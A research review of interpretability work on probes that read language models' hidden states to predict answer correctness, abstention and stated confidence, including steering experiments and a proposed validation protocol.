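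The same problem affects their analysis of how steering works. They attribute 67% of its effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to answering, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. But the model always picks the most probable option, so a large enough shift of probability towards an answer changes the choice by definition.

Kumaran and colleagues also looked for information about correctness that might affect abstention independently of confidence. A probe on the state just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. After they accounted for token-based and verbalised confidence, the remaining correctness signal predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, which is close to chance. In this setting, the model abstained when its confidence was low, and there was no sign that it had better information about its errors. A state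 from after the answer, which a scoring pass would normally use, might contain more information.

Two other studies extend the steering result to other vectors and behaviours. Kumaran's study of commitment steered Gemma 4 along a direction specific to verbalised confidence, and this also changed how often the model later withheld its answers. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* tested delegation, where the model can pass a question on. The researchers found directions related to uncertainty in the model's answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions. These directions carried over to other datasets, to stated confidence and to delegation, and steering along them changed how often the model delegated. Removing them had weaker and more selective effects, which suggests that they can influence delegation but that the model can also delegate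 without them.

None of these vectors came from a correctness probe. A researcher could test such a probe directly by steering along its weights w. This causal test needs a probe from an earlier layer, because a standard transformer doesn't pass the final-layer states of the answer's tokens on to later tokens. A final-layer score may still predict the model's decision, because earlier layers can supply the same information to the score and the decision.

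### How the model arrives at its stated confidence

A correctness score might also predict the confidence a model states. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, investigated where stated confidence comes from, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a question and its finished answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence. Because the request comes after the line break, it cannot affect the hidden state there.

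Steering at the line break raised or lowered the confidence the model then stated, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the next token had no effect. The researchers also copied the line-break state from an answer with low stated confidence into the forward pass for an answer with high stated confidence. Stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer in the text had not changed. Copying a state between two high-confidence answers had much less effect, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the fall.

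The line-break state therefore contains information that the model later uses to state its confidence, and a scoring pass can include this state by adding a line break after the answer. The information goes beyond the answer's token probabilities, since a probe on the line-break state explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for six measures based on those probabilities combined.

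In the same experiment, Kumaran and colleagues could predict correctness from hidden states at several positions, including some where steering did not change the model's stated confidence. So the information a probe finds at one position may not affect the model's behaviour from that position.

The line-break state may also help predict how the model handles its mistakes. In Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, models checked their answers and then tried to correct them. Line-break states predicted which errors a model would detect, even after accounting for verbalised confidence. They also predicted which errors it could correct, whereas verbalised confidence and token probabilities did not.

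### Accuracy and stated confidence in different directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one linear probe to predict a model's accuracy on a question over 50 attempts and another to predict the confidence it stated. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was below 0.04 at every layer. The weights might be expected to be more similar if the model stated its confidence by drawing on the same information as a correctness probe.

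A low cosine similarity between two probes is weak evidence that they measure different things. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of magnitude about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so nearly any two unrelated vectors look orthogonal. Orthogonal probes can also give the same scores. If two entries of the hidden state are always equal, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second, with the same weight, have a cosine similarity of 0 but score every answer identically. The covariance between the scores w₁ · h and w₂ · h is w₁ᵀΣw₂, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, and it is usually nonzero even when the weights are orthogonal.

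Miao and Ungar therefore made more demanding comparisons, using ten directions for each target. The confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance after they removed all ten accuracy directions, and the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% after they removed the confidence directions. Across all layers, the highest correlation between any combination of accuracy directions and any combination of confidence directions was 0.40. So the two kinds of information are mostly separate in this model.

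This is limited evidence about a scoring pass, because Miao and Ungar used hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model answered. Their original probes also used separate prompts, one asking only for a solution and the other only for a confidence rating. They measured the cosine similarity between the average difference in hidden states for high and low confidence and the average difference for high and low accuracy. It went from as high as 0.26 with the rating-only prompt to as low as −0.63 with a prompt that asked for both. They attribute this change to reasoning interfering with the confidence rating. But the combined prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the hidden states came from before either, so the wording of the task may be a better explanation.

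Steering changed the model's stated confidence without any change to the question. For Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 86% with the vector added and 18% with it subtracted. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set the strength of steering for each question, so that stated confidence would roughly match the probe's prediction. This reduced the expected calibration error from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama and from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B. The result shows that the probe contained useful information that was missing from the model's stated confidence. But the researchers created the link between the probe and stated confidence, so the result is not evidence that the model uses the accuracy direction without this intervention.

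### Features that appear only with errors

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for separate parts of hidden states associated with errors and with uncertainty. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. For Llama-3.1-8B, each layer's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, and the set has 32,768 features.

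The researchers grouped the model's multiple-choice answers by correctness and confidence, which they measured by how concentrated the option probabilities were. They compared confident wrong answers with confident right ones to find features associated with errors, and uncertain right answers with confident right ones to find features associated with uncertainty. To see what a feature does, they set it to zero at the last token and let the model continue.

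| When the feature is more active | Number in Llama | Number in Gemma-2-9B | Effect of suppressing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only with uncertainty | 700 | 7,766 | The worst single feature lowered accuracy by 10.2 points in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma |
| Only with errors | 255 | 3,778 | Little or no change in accuracy for 68% of those tested in Llama and 42% in Gemma |
| With both | 102 | 934 | A selected group raised accuracy by 1.1 points in Llama and 0.2 in Gemma |

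Most of the tested features that marked only errors were inert in Llama, but fewer than half were inert in Gemma. The average effect on accuracy was close to zero in both models. This fits the warning from the work on stated confidence, since a probe could in principle use such features to predict errors that the model does not act on.

However, the error-only features may not be related to errors. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features at a 5% significance level without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 features were unrelated to errors, about 250 would pass by chance in the required direction. When the researchers moved the boundary between confident and uncertain answers, only 7.5% of Llama's error-only features stayed in that category, and most of the others moved to the group associated with both errors and uncertainty. A classifier trained on the error-only features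 predicted correctness barely better than chance. If these features have little to do with errors, suppressing them would do nothing.

The suppression test also measured only which option the model chose and how uncertain it was. A feature that signals an error might make a model withhold its answer or state low confidence without helping it find the right option. Suppressing features while the model decides whether to abstain would be a more relevant test.

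Patel and colleagues did test abstention in another way. Three features from layer 18 of Llama, associated with both errors and uncertainty, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 for the entropy of the model's option probabilities. Rejecting answers with low scores raised accuracy from 62% to 81%, with 53% of questions still answered. When Llama could choose "I don't know" itself, accuracy rose only to 63.7%, but it still answered 91% of questions. Most of the gap between 81% and 63.7% comes from withholding far more answers. At 90% coverage, the three features gave an accuracy of 66.0%, about two percentage points above Llama's own abstention, so they were a better guide to which answers to withhold.

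### A protocol for behavioural validation

These experiments suggest the following procedure for a probe that scores finished answers.

1. Train the probe on correctness and freeze it. Leave replies such as "I don't know" out of the training data, so that the probe can't learn about withholding from its labels.
2. Score answers to new questions before the model learns that it will have to make a decision. Record token-based confidence, verbalised confidence, answer length and question difficulty for the same answers.
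3. Offer each decision in a separate copy of the conversation. One copy might let the model withhold the answer, another might let it delegate the question, and a third might say "I think that's wrong" without suggesting an alternative.
4. Run a small pilot to check that both outcomes are common among right and wrong answers. With 67 repeated and 14 replaced errors, as in Tran's main experiment, chance alone could easily give an AUROC of 0.66. With 200 of each, it would rarely exceed 0.56.
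5. Calculate the AUROC for the decision and for correctness on the same answers. Then calculate the AUROC for the decision among right answers and among wrong answers separately. A perfect right-or-wrong score would get 0.5 in both groups, so a higher figure shows that the probe's score also reflects something else, such as commitment or the difficulty of the question.
6. Check whether the score improves a prediction based on the other measures from step 2, and compare it with probes trained on shuffled labels. If the probe has to score a later turn, test it on held-out right and wrong answers from that turn too, since its scores may drift.
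7. Steer along the probe's own weights at a layer before the last, and compare the effect with that of random vectors of the same length. Measure the change separately for right and wrong answers, and check that steering hasn't simply made one option or phrase more likely.
8. Remove the probe's direction as well as adding to it. If adding it changes the decision but removing it doesn't, the model probably has other ways to reach the same decision.
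9. Repeat the whole test on at least one other model. Tran's result held up on held-out questions for only two of the six models.

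## Whether the probe shows that the model knows it is right

Researchers who find that a probe can predict a model's errors often describe the model as knowing more than it says. The argument for that description has four premises:

1. A probe on the model's hidden states separates its right answers from its wrong ones.
2. Surface cues, such as the topic of the question or the length of the answer, do not explain the separation.
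3. The model's own hidden states predict its errors better than another model's do.
4. The information is missing from the model's outputs.

All four premises are needed to conclude that the model has knowledge about its answers that it does not express. If surface cues explain the separation, a classifier could find it in the text alone. If another model's states do equally well, the probe has detected something about the question or the answer, not something this particular model has learned. If the outputs already contain the information, the model is already expressing it. The steering experiments tested whether the model acts on the information, which the argument doesn't require.

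### Right answers that the model rarely gives

Much of the early evidence came from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), which located the exact answer within four models' free-form responses, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.85 at the last token of the exact answer, but only 0.71 at the last token of the whole response. The best token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.75. The position mattered much less for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the probe's AUROC was 0.83 at the end of the exact answer and 0.81 at the end of the response.

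Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. For some groups of questions that the model usually got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. They concluded that a model can encode the right answer and still keep generating a wrong one.

Part of that gain comes from how they grouped the questions. Suppose a model answers "John Adams" 20 times and "George Washington", the correct answer, 10 times. A majority vote is wrong on every question of this kind by definition, while picking one of the 30 answers at random would be right a third of the time. Any method that doesn't always follow the most common answer will look good on such a group. Accuracy over all questions is a fairer test, and it also rose on the three tasks they tried.

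The overall gain from choosing answers with a probe can be small. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions with three models. Always taking the most probable next token gave an average accuracy of 21.2%. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest sequence probability gave 22.3%, and using a probe to choose gave 23.7%.

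The probes also transferred poorly between datasets. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one of ten datasets and tested it on another, it rarely beat the token-probability score. They counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 to allow for signals that reverse between datasets, so a probe in use would do worse. They took the poor transfer as evidence against a universal signal of truth inside the model.

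### False statements that sound plausible to the model

The statements that Azaria and Mitchell used to train SAPLMA included some obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that zebras fly. Servedio and colleagues (*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*) replaced them with false statements to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones. A SAPLMA probe on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, trained on the original statements, was 83% accurate on statements of the same kind and 74% accurate on the new ones. Training on the new statements raised accuracy on them to 77%. So the first probe had not relied entirely on the false statements being improbable.

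Answers that the models wrote themselves were much harder for probes to classify. Servedio and colleagues trained and tested probes on each model's answers to TriviaQA questions that it got right in about half of ten attempts. For both models, average accuracy was between about 56% and 59% at every layer tested, compared with about 50% for guessing.

This is a stricter test than most because the model answers each question correctly about as often as incorrectly, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising hard questions. But the test therefore includes only questions that the model answers inconsistently, and a model that is guessing between two names may have no knowledge of the right one for a probe to detect. We can infer little from the result about questions that the model answers consistently.

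Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned about the subject. They argue that recall can produce errors as well as facts, which would explain why some errors are so hard to detect. A model asked where Barack Obama was born may answer "Chicago" because the two names often occur together in its training data. A model asked about the birthplace of an obscure person has nothing to recall and may just produce a common city name.

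Cheang and colleagues told the two kinds of error apart by blocking attention from the tokens that name the subject and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Of Llama-3-8B's 8,787 errors, 1,406 were associated. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers.

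| Score | Associated, Llama | Unassociated, Llama | Associated, Mistral | Unassociated, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer probe | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer's token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The difference is large, and it matches the pattern for errors that a model makes consistently. Orgad and colleagues found that probes identified questions with one dominant wrong answer with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew many different answers.

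Some of the difference follows from the labelling. Associated errors are by definition those that depend on the subject at least as strongly as a typical correct answer does, so a probe that detects this dependence can't separate them from correct answers. This makes the experiment a useful control, because it shows how well a probe can tell right from wrong when recall no longer distinguishes them. The scores of 0.69 and 0.63 are still above chance, though this could be simply because some relations, such as birthplaces, are harder than others. The word "mainly" in the paper's subtitle is therefore about right. These probes also used the state from which the model was about to produce its answer, and a state from after the answer might contain more information about whether it is correct.

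### Familiar names and other cues

The page-view figures cast doubt on the second premise. A count of visits to a Wikipedia article uses nothing from inside the model, yet it detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, not far below the probe's 0.93. Models often get obscure subjects wrong, so a probe can do well by detecting that a subject is obscure.

Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, measured how much of a probe's success depends on such cues. They gave the model only the names and nouns from each question, listed after "This text discusses...", and trained a probe on the resulting hidden states to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. This probe recovered 75% of the original probe's AUROC above 0.5 on TriviaQA and 76% on MATH, a set of competition problems in which words such as "eigenvalue" indicate the topic.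 It recovered none on GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems, presumably because a word like "savings" doesn't reveal how hard the calculation is.

Whether familiarity counts as a surface cue is debatable. How familiar a name is to a model depends on the model's training, so familiarity is partly a fact about the model. But it concerns the question's subject and is the same for every answer to that question, so it can't show that the model knows a particular answer is right.

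Kazei compared a probe with features of the prompt, including the question's difficulty category. The hidden state improved the prediction of correctness by 2.4 percentage points overall, which was within the noise, and made it 2.5 points worse on obscure questions. Kazei argues that this is to be expected because correctness depends on the world as well as on the model's computation, and a model can produce a right answer without representing that it is right. A refusal comes from the model's own computation, so the hidden state must contain some trace of it.

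The best support for the second premise is the earlier comparisons between answers to the same question. Probes often did better than chance in these comparisons, but by much less than their usual AUROC suggests. Gekhman and colleagues based their whole study on such comparisons, and their results on the fourth premise are the main reason to take the argument seriously.

### The model's own states and another model's

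If a probe on Gemma's hidden states predicts Llama's errors as well as a probe on Llama's own, then the probe on Llama's states gives no evidence that Llama has special access to its own knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using hidden states from the end of the question. They trained every probe on the target model's correctness labels and varied only which model the hidden states came from.

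On the full test sets, Llama and Qwen had no advantage in predicting their own errors. Gemma had a small advantage on factual questions, but its states were also usually the best for predicting the other two models' errors, so they may simply contain more information about questions in general. No model had an advantage on mathematics.

On average, any two of the three models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this agreement was hiding a real difference between a model's own states and another model's, because anything in Gemma's states that predicts Gemma's success will usually predict Llama's too. So they tested the same probes only on questions that one of the two models got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states then predicted its success better than the other model's states did, in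 all nine combinations of model and dataset. On mathematics they still had no advantage, and on GSM1K another model's states usually did better.

The factual advantage is small, closing about 5% of the distance between the other model's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. When Ashuach and colleagues added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to the comparison, the advantage of the original three models on TriviaQA was between 0.015 and 0.034, averaged over layers. Those figures imply that the models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the questions where models disagreed.

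The test also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. If Gemma's states perfectly predicted whether Gemma would be right, and contained nothing specific to Llama, then out of 100 questions, a probe on those states would predict Llama's result correctly on the 80 where the models agree and wrongly on the 20 where they don't. Llama's own probe could do better on those 20 just by guessing. The advantage of a model's own probe is therefore good evidence that hidden states contain something specific to one model, but it doesn't establish that the information was in the target model's states. Ashuach and colleagues consider a different objection, that the questions are harder, and reply that this should have hurt both probes equally. That reply doesn't address cases where the other model's states lead its probe to the wrong prediction.

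Kadavath and colleagues found more direct support. Each of their two models gave higher P(IK) values to the questions that only it answered correctly, but the difference was modest and the researchers had fine-tuned both models.

None of these tests used finished answers, and adding the answer changes the comparison, because a second model that has learned who the first US president was can recognise "John Adams" as wrong, whatever the first model has learned. This is one reason probes can work on text that another model wrote. A fair test of self-knowledge after answering would therefore need models of similar ability and answers on which they disagree.

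### Whether the outputs lack the information

Gekhman and colleagues gave the idea of hidden knowledge a precise definition. For one question, they take every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

K depends on how one scores the answers. An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, including P(True), while an internal score can use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

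One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table gives the scores from Gemma-2-9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Sequence probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
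| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Sequence probability ranks three pairs correctly, P(True) ranks five and the probe ranks all eight, so their K values are 0.375, 0.625 and 1.

Across three models and four kinds of fact (spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors), the probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score. This gap is relative, so 0.70 against 0.50 would be a 40% gap. It was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral-7B and 14% for Llama-3-8B, and a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B gave 12.5%. P(True) was the best external score in every case, and Llama's gap was small because its P(True) was good.

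Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 56% of the questions, all the sampled answers were wrong, so they added the correct answer by hand. In 9% of questions, the probe then scored the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never generated it in the 1,000 samples.

The probe's training data suggest another possible explanation for this. The correct examples were the model's most probable answers, while the incorrect ones came from repeated sampling at high randomness. The probe could have learned partly to prefer clean, standard names over odd ones, and the answers added by hand were standard names from a database. This is unlikely to explain everything, because many of the wrong answers were ordinary names too. Adding wrong names from the same database would be a simple check.

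A more general problem, as in earlier comparisons, is that only the probe was trained on labelled answers. Gekhman and colleagues let no person or company appear in both the training and test questions, so the probe could not have learned the facts themselves, but it could still have learned what a correct answer tends to look like in this task. They call their estimate of hidden knowledge a lower bound because a better probe might find more. But they tried only three external scores, and a better one would shrink the gap. Training a classifier on the token probabilities with the same labels would make the comparison more even.

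If the fourth premise covers everything the model outputs, it is almost certainly false for a linear probe on the final layer, because the full set of next-token scores already contains everything such a probe can use. The information may be missing only from the few summaries that people normally calculate, such as sequence probability. Only a probe on an earlier layer can find information that the final layer has lost. Gekhman and colleagues used separate questions to choose the best layer for each probe, so their result doesn't depend on the final layer.

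Poorly implemented baselines can also create an apparent gap. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined the default version of P(True) in lm-polygraph, a widely used software library. The prompt offers the options (A) True and (B) False, but the library reads the probability of the word "True", which is often not what the model is about to write. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the models often answered the quoted question with C or D instead of judging the proposed answer. For Qwen3-4B, the library's score had an AUROC of 0.423 on MMLU and 0.185 on TriviaQA, both worse than chance. Comparing the probabilities of A and B after a short lead-in raised the average AUROC on MMLU by 0.129. Orgad and colleagues report a P(True) AUROC as low as 0.40 in one of their comparisons. They may not have had the same problem, but a score well below chance is a reason to check the prompt before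 concluding that the model can't express what it knows.

A weak baseline can have the same effect. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used 50 labelled questions to find the average difference between the hidden states for correct and incorrect options, and then chose the option furthest along that direction. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, this method was 80% accurate, against 48% for a baseline that scored the text of each option separately by its length-corrected probability. The model may do much better than 48% when it sees all the options together and picks a letter, so the gain doesn't show that the information is missing from its outputs.

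The gains over this baseline were largest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where they reached 38 to 52 percentage points. Confident answers in that set tend to be wrong, so the direction may partly separate cautious wording from confident wording. The method did not help when a model wrote its own answers. On TriviaQA, choosing among five generated answers with the ARC-Challenge direction was 35.3% accurate, against 36.0% for always taking the most probable next token. A perfect choice would have reached 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the difference in format between the short options used to find the direction and the model's longer answers. They also found that directions for different kinds of task were nearly orthogonal in most of their models, but low cosine similarity alone is weak evidence that two directions measure different things.

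Other comparisons suggest that hidden states add some information beyond the outputs, though usually not much. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of a probe's signal on average across 14 models. The rest varied with the model's design and training, and output scores could not recover it. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to a combination of output scores raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a second task, which depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004, but the output scores were already close to perfect.

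Better evidence for the fourth premise may come from outside question answering. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained linear probes on hidden states to estimate economic statistics, using a few dozen labelled examples. The probes were often more accurate than the figures the language model gave in text, especially for less common statistics, and this held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Here too, the probes had the advantage of labels. But probes trained on other statistics could also beat the text output on a statistic for which they had no labels. This shows that hidden states can contain usable information that the model's text leaves out, although the information is about the world and not about whether a given answer is right.

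Even if a probe really is more accurate than a model's outputs, that doesn't mean the model knows correct answers that it doesn't give. The talk *Cognitive Dissonance*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a typical result in which a model is right on 70% of questions and a probe on 75%. The model could know the answers to the extra 5% and say something false. But the same figures could equally arise if only the probe were right on 15% of all questions and only the model were right on 10%. The probe and the outputs would then be different estimates with different errors.

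### Useful without self-knowledge

A bank can use the probe to withhold wrong answers even if the model knows nothing about itself. If another model's hidden states predict the errors equally well, the third premise is false, but the bank can then run the probe on whichever model is cheapest or easiest to access.

A probe can still work if the model's outputs contain the same information, but a simpler score, such as a properly implemented P(True), may then be good enough and wouldn't need labelled answers. Relying on surface cues is riskier. A probe that detects obscure subjects will work as long as obscure subjects cause the errors, but it may fail when the model gains access to a search engine.

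A probe can also support the claim that a model has hidden knowledge and still give poor confidence scores. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked all the answers perfectly but scored the best one at 0.465 and the other correct one at 0.080. A system that withheld answers scoring below 0.5 would have withheld both.

The first premise is different, because the probe becomes less useful wherever that premise fails. Associated errors are most common on well-known subjects. For the most popular subjects in the study by Cheang and colleagues, 52% of Llama-3-8B's answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. About three in ten errors were therefore the kind that the probe detects poorly. Someone whose users mostly ask about famous people and places should test a probe on associated errors separately, since a good average AUROC may come largely from obscure subjects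 that those users rarely ask about.
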